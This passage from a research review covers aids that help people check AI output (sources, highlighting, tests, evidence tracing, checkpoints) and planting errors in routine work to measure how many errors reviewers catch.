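An explanation that doesn't make checking easier can still lower the user's estimate of *p*, the chance of an error. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, but people finished faster with them.

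Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when decisions were easy but not when they were hard, which seems to contradict the maze studies. Their explanations were feature-based, showing how much each piece of information counted towards the AI's prediction. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall without knowing the way out of the maze. But to judge whether an AI gave too much weight to a patient's age, people need to know some medicine, and those who do will probably find the decision easier anyway.

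Comparable cases may be more useful than feature-based explanations. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports that feature-based explanations increased over-reliance, while explanations based on examples led to better decisions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) argues that a justification helps users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it brings in outside information suited to the subject. The most common way to do this is to show the source.

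### Links and source passages

A link or a quoted passage lets the user compare an answer with the text it supposedly came from. This can expose invented facts and misreadings, but not mistakes in the source itself.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer factual questions with ChatGPT. People reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. In four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer. The researchers then ran a larger experiment in which, according to Blanchard and colleagues, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

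*To Believe or Not To Believe* provides the best figures on checking time. Three groups judged answers drawn from articles about endangered animals, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third had an AI's explanation. The catch rates and false rejection rates below are rough estimates from the published averages.

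| What people could consult | Seconds per answer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% | 86% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% | 83% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% | 81% |

The paragraphs saved about 13 seconds per answer without lowering the catch rate. They probably led people to reject more correct answers because three paragraphs don't always contain everything needed to confirm a summary or a list.

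The low catch rate with AI explanations is partly excusable. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain its verdict, but they had actually asked that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one. People who accepted its verdict had reason to think they were getting a second opinion.

The best aid also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If these rates held for a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, then out of every hundred answers, people with the paragraphs would miss about one error and reject 15 correct answers, while people with the AI explanation would miss three errors and reject two correct answers. The paragraphs would be the better choice only if a missed error did at least about seven times as much harm as a needless rejection.

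The researchers excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the aid, so the results apply to people who use it, and most people may not. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions of their own. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, even though hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check.

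People may treat a citation as proof instead of checking it. Ding and colleagues found that citations made people trust answers more, even when the links came from other people's questions, though relevant links raised trust further. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested nearly 5,000 American adults and found that both valid and invalid links raised trust in AI search results. Neither study measured how many errors people caught.

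### Highlighting doubtful words

A language model calculates a probability for each word or part of a word it produces, and an interface can colour those with a low probability so that the user knows where to look first. This can expose errors in the coloured text, but not errors to which the model assigned a high probability.

Spatharioti and colleagues had people choose cars using an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong information. Colouring the figures by the model's confidence helped people notice errors and choose more accurately. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting and other measures on reasoning problems and numerical estimates. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, such measures reduced over-reliance but did not make people better at relying on the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong.

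For code, the benefit of highlighting seems to depend heavily on what is highlighted. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers AI suggestions with different highlighting. Marking the parts with the lowest probability was no better than marking nothing. Marking the parts that a separate model predicted a programmer would be most likely to edit led to faster work and more targeted edits. A model may split its probability between two good names for a variable, so low probability often marks a harmless choice.

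Highlighting can also lower people's trust in AI answers, even when the model's confidence is high. Li and Aral coloured high-confidence passages green and low-confidence ones orange, and the colours reduced trust in the answers in both cases.

The main danger of highlighting is that people stop reading the text that isn't highlighted. The breast-screening readers in the British eye-tracking study similarly spent less time on cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors without highlighting, but with it catches 80% of the errors in highlighted text and 20% of the rest. The highlighting then helps only if it covers more than half of the errors. If it covers 40% of them, the overall catch rate falls from 50% to 44%.

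### Automated tests for code

An automated test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. The programmer sees a pass or a failure within seconds, instead of working through the code in their head. A test can expose a loop that stops one item too early, but only if the test covers a case where the last item matters.

Small experiments suggest that running code makes it easier to judge. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2024), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues gave some of their 17 participants an editor that continuously displayed the values a program was producing. The editor reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI-generated code, and lowered mental effort on some tasks. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues had an AI propose tests and asked 15 programmers whether each test described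 what they wanted. With this help, the programmers judged AI-written code more accurately and found the work less demanding.

The new risk is that a programmer treats passing tests as proof that the code is correct. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, gave a standard set of coding problems about 80 times as many tests. The models' scores fell by up to 29%, because some of the code that had passed the original tests was wrong. A user who sees only that the code passed can't tell how thorough the tests were. The participant in Perry's study who submitted an insecure signature had also written tests, and the code had passed them.

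### Tracing an answer back to its evidence

Some errors occur before a model writes its answer, for example when the software searches for the wrong thing. *VArify* (Lee, Lam et al., 2026) describes a system that lets food scientists inspect those earlier steps. Its chatbot draws on a database built from more than 155,000 papers, which links foods to the chemicals they contain and chemicals to diseases. Users first see a summary of the evidence and a diagram of the links, then tick a box to reveal the answer. They can open a link to read the sentence behind it, or correct a search and run it again.

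Six food scientists tried the system. One noticed that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease" instead of "heart disease", corrected the term and got a fuller answer. The same person doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric, and found that researchers in the original study had injected the curcumin. A reader who saw only the chatbot's answer would have been unlikely to find the cause of either mistake.

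Lee, Lam and colleagues did not measure how often users caught errors or how long they took, and they don't claim that the system reduces over-reliance. They warn that users may rely too heavily on the opening summary, because a language model writes it and may leave something out. Users also can't tell from the diagram that the search missed relevant evidence unless they already expect to find that evidence. In an earlier trial with plain tables and planted errors, some of the five participants checked only a few rows that matched the answer and then stopped.

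Checking is also easier when the evidence comes in a form the user already knows how to read. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists use an AI agent to analyse images of tissue. Four opened an outside image viewer to inspect the data or results. One biologist wanted to look at the cells directly but received static charts, and getting a working view took 24 minutes from the first failed attempt.

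### A literature-review tool with compulsory checks

Even when a tool shows its evidence and requires approval, many users may not check its work. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool that finds papers, analyses them and drafts a literature review, with three points where the user has to confirm its work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two (35%) chose 4 or 5 out of 5, which the researchers interpret as being willing to accept the output unchecked.

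People who expected the tool to save more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more (a correlation of 0.30). This doesn't establish that expecting to save time makes people stop checking, because the researchers did not vary how much time the tool saved. Someone enthusiastic about AI would probably give high ratings on both questions. The influence could also run the other way, since a person who doesn't plan to check the report can expect to finish sooner.

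The measure of time was also weak. Participants were guessing because none of them completed a full review. The questionnaire offered only different amounts of time saved, so participants could not report that they expected the tool to slow them down.

Islam and colleagues suggest making users open a cited source or confirm particular claims at the riskiest stages. This would combine a forcing function with an easier check, so the required step would at least show users the evidence.

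### Test errors in routine work

An employer who provides these aids can test whether people use them well by planting errors in ordinary work, and regulators could ask for such tests as evidence of oversight. Airports have run such tests for decades with software called *threat image projection*, which occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately afterwards that the threat was fictional, and the software records whether they caught it.

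Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe used a similar method in a breast-screening clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer. Planted cases can therefore reveal a weakness that would not show up in an ordinary test, where errors are common.

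They may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues found that people were better at finding rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. The practice mainly made people more willing to report a target, which also tends to produce more false alarms.

Evidence from automated advice supports the same conclusion. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The closest experiment with a chatbot is Shaw and Nave's third, in which people caught a larger share of errors when given both feedback and pay. Both were laboratory experiments, so neither shows how test errors would affect checking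 over months of real work with AI suggestions.

The time this takes depends on how many errors the employer plants. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 suggestions a day, four of them wrong. If the employer corrupted 16 of the correct ones, the error rate would rise from 2% to 10%. If each planted error took 30 seconds to deal with, the reviewer would lose eight minutes a day. If the catch rate for real errors rose from 50% to 70%, the reviewer would catch 0.8 more of them a day, or one for every ten minutes spent on planted errors. But the reviewer would also miss about five planted errors a day, and the software would have to remove every one before it reached a patient or a customer.

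An employer who mainly wants to measure the normal catch rate would have to plant fewer errors, perhaps two a day, and would learn more slowly. After ten working days, a reviewer who had caught 12 of 20 planted errors would have a measured catch rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to about ten points would take 50 working days in total.

The same records can give an estimate of how many real errors remain, a method the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed in the 1970s. If the reviewer who caught 12 of the 20 planted errors also found nine real ones, the best guess is that there were 15 real errors, six of which got through.

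This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Beck's participants caught far more garbled digits than errors of definition, so an employer who planted only garbled digits could greatly underestimate how many real errors remained.
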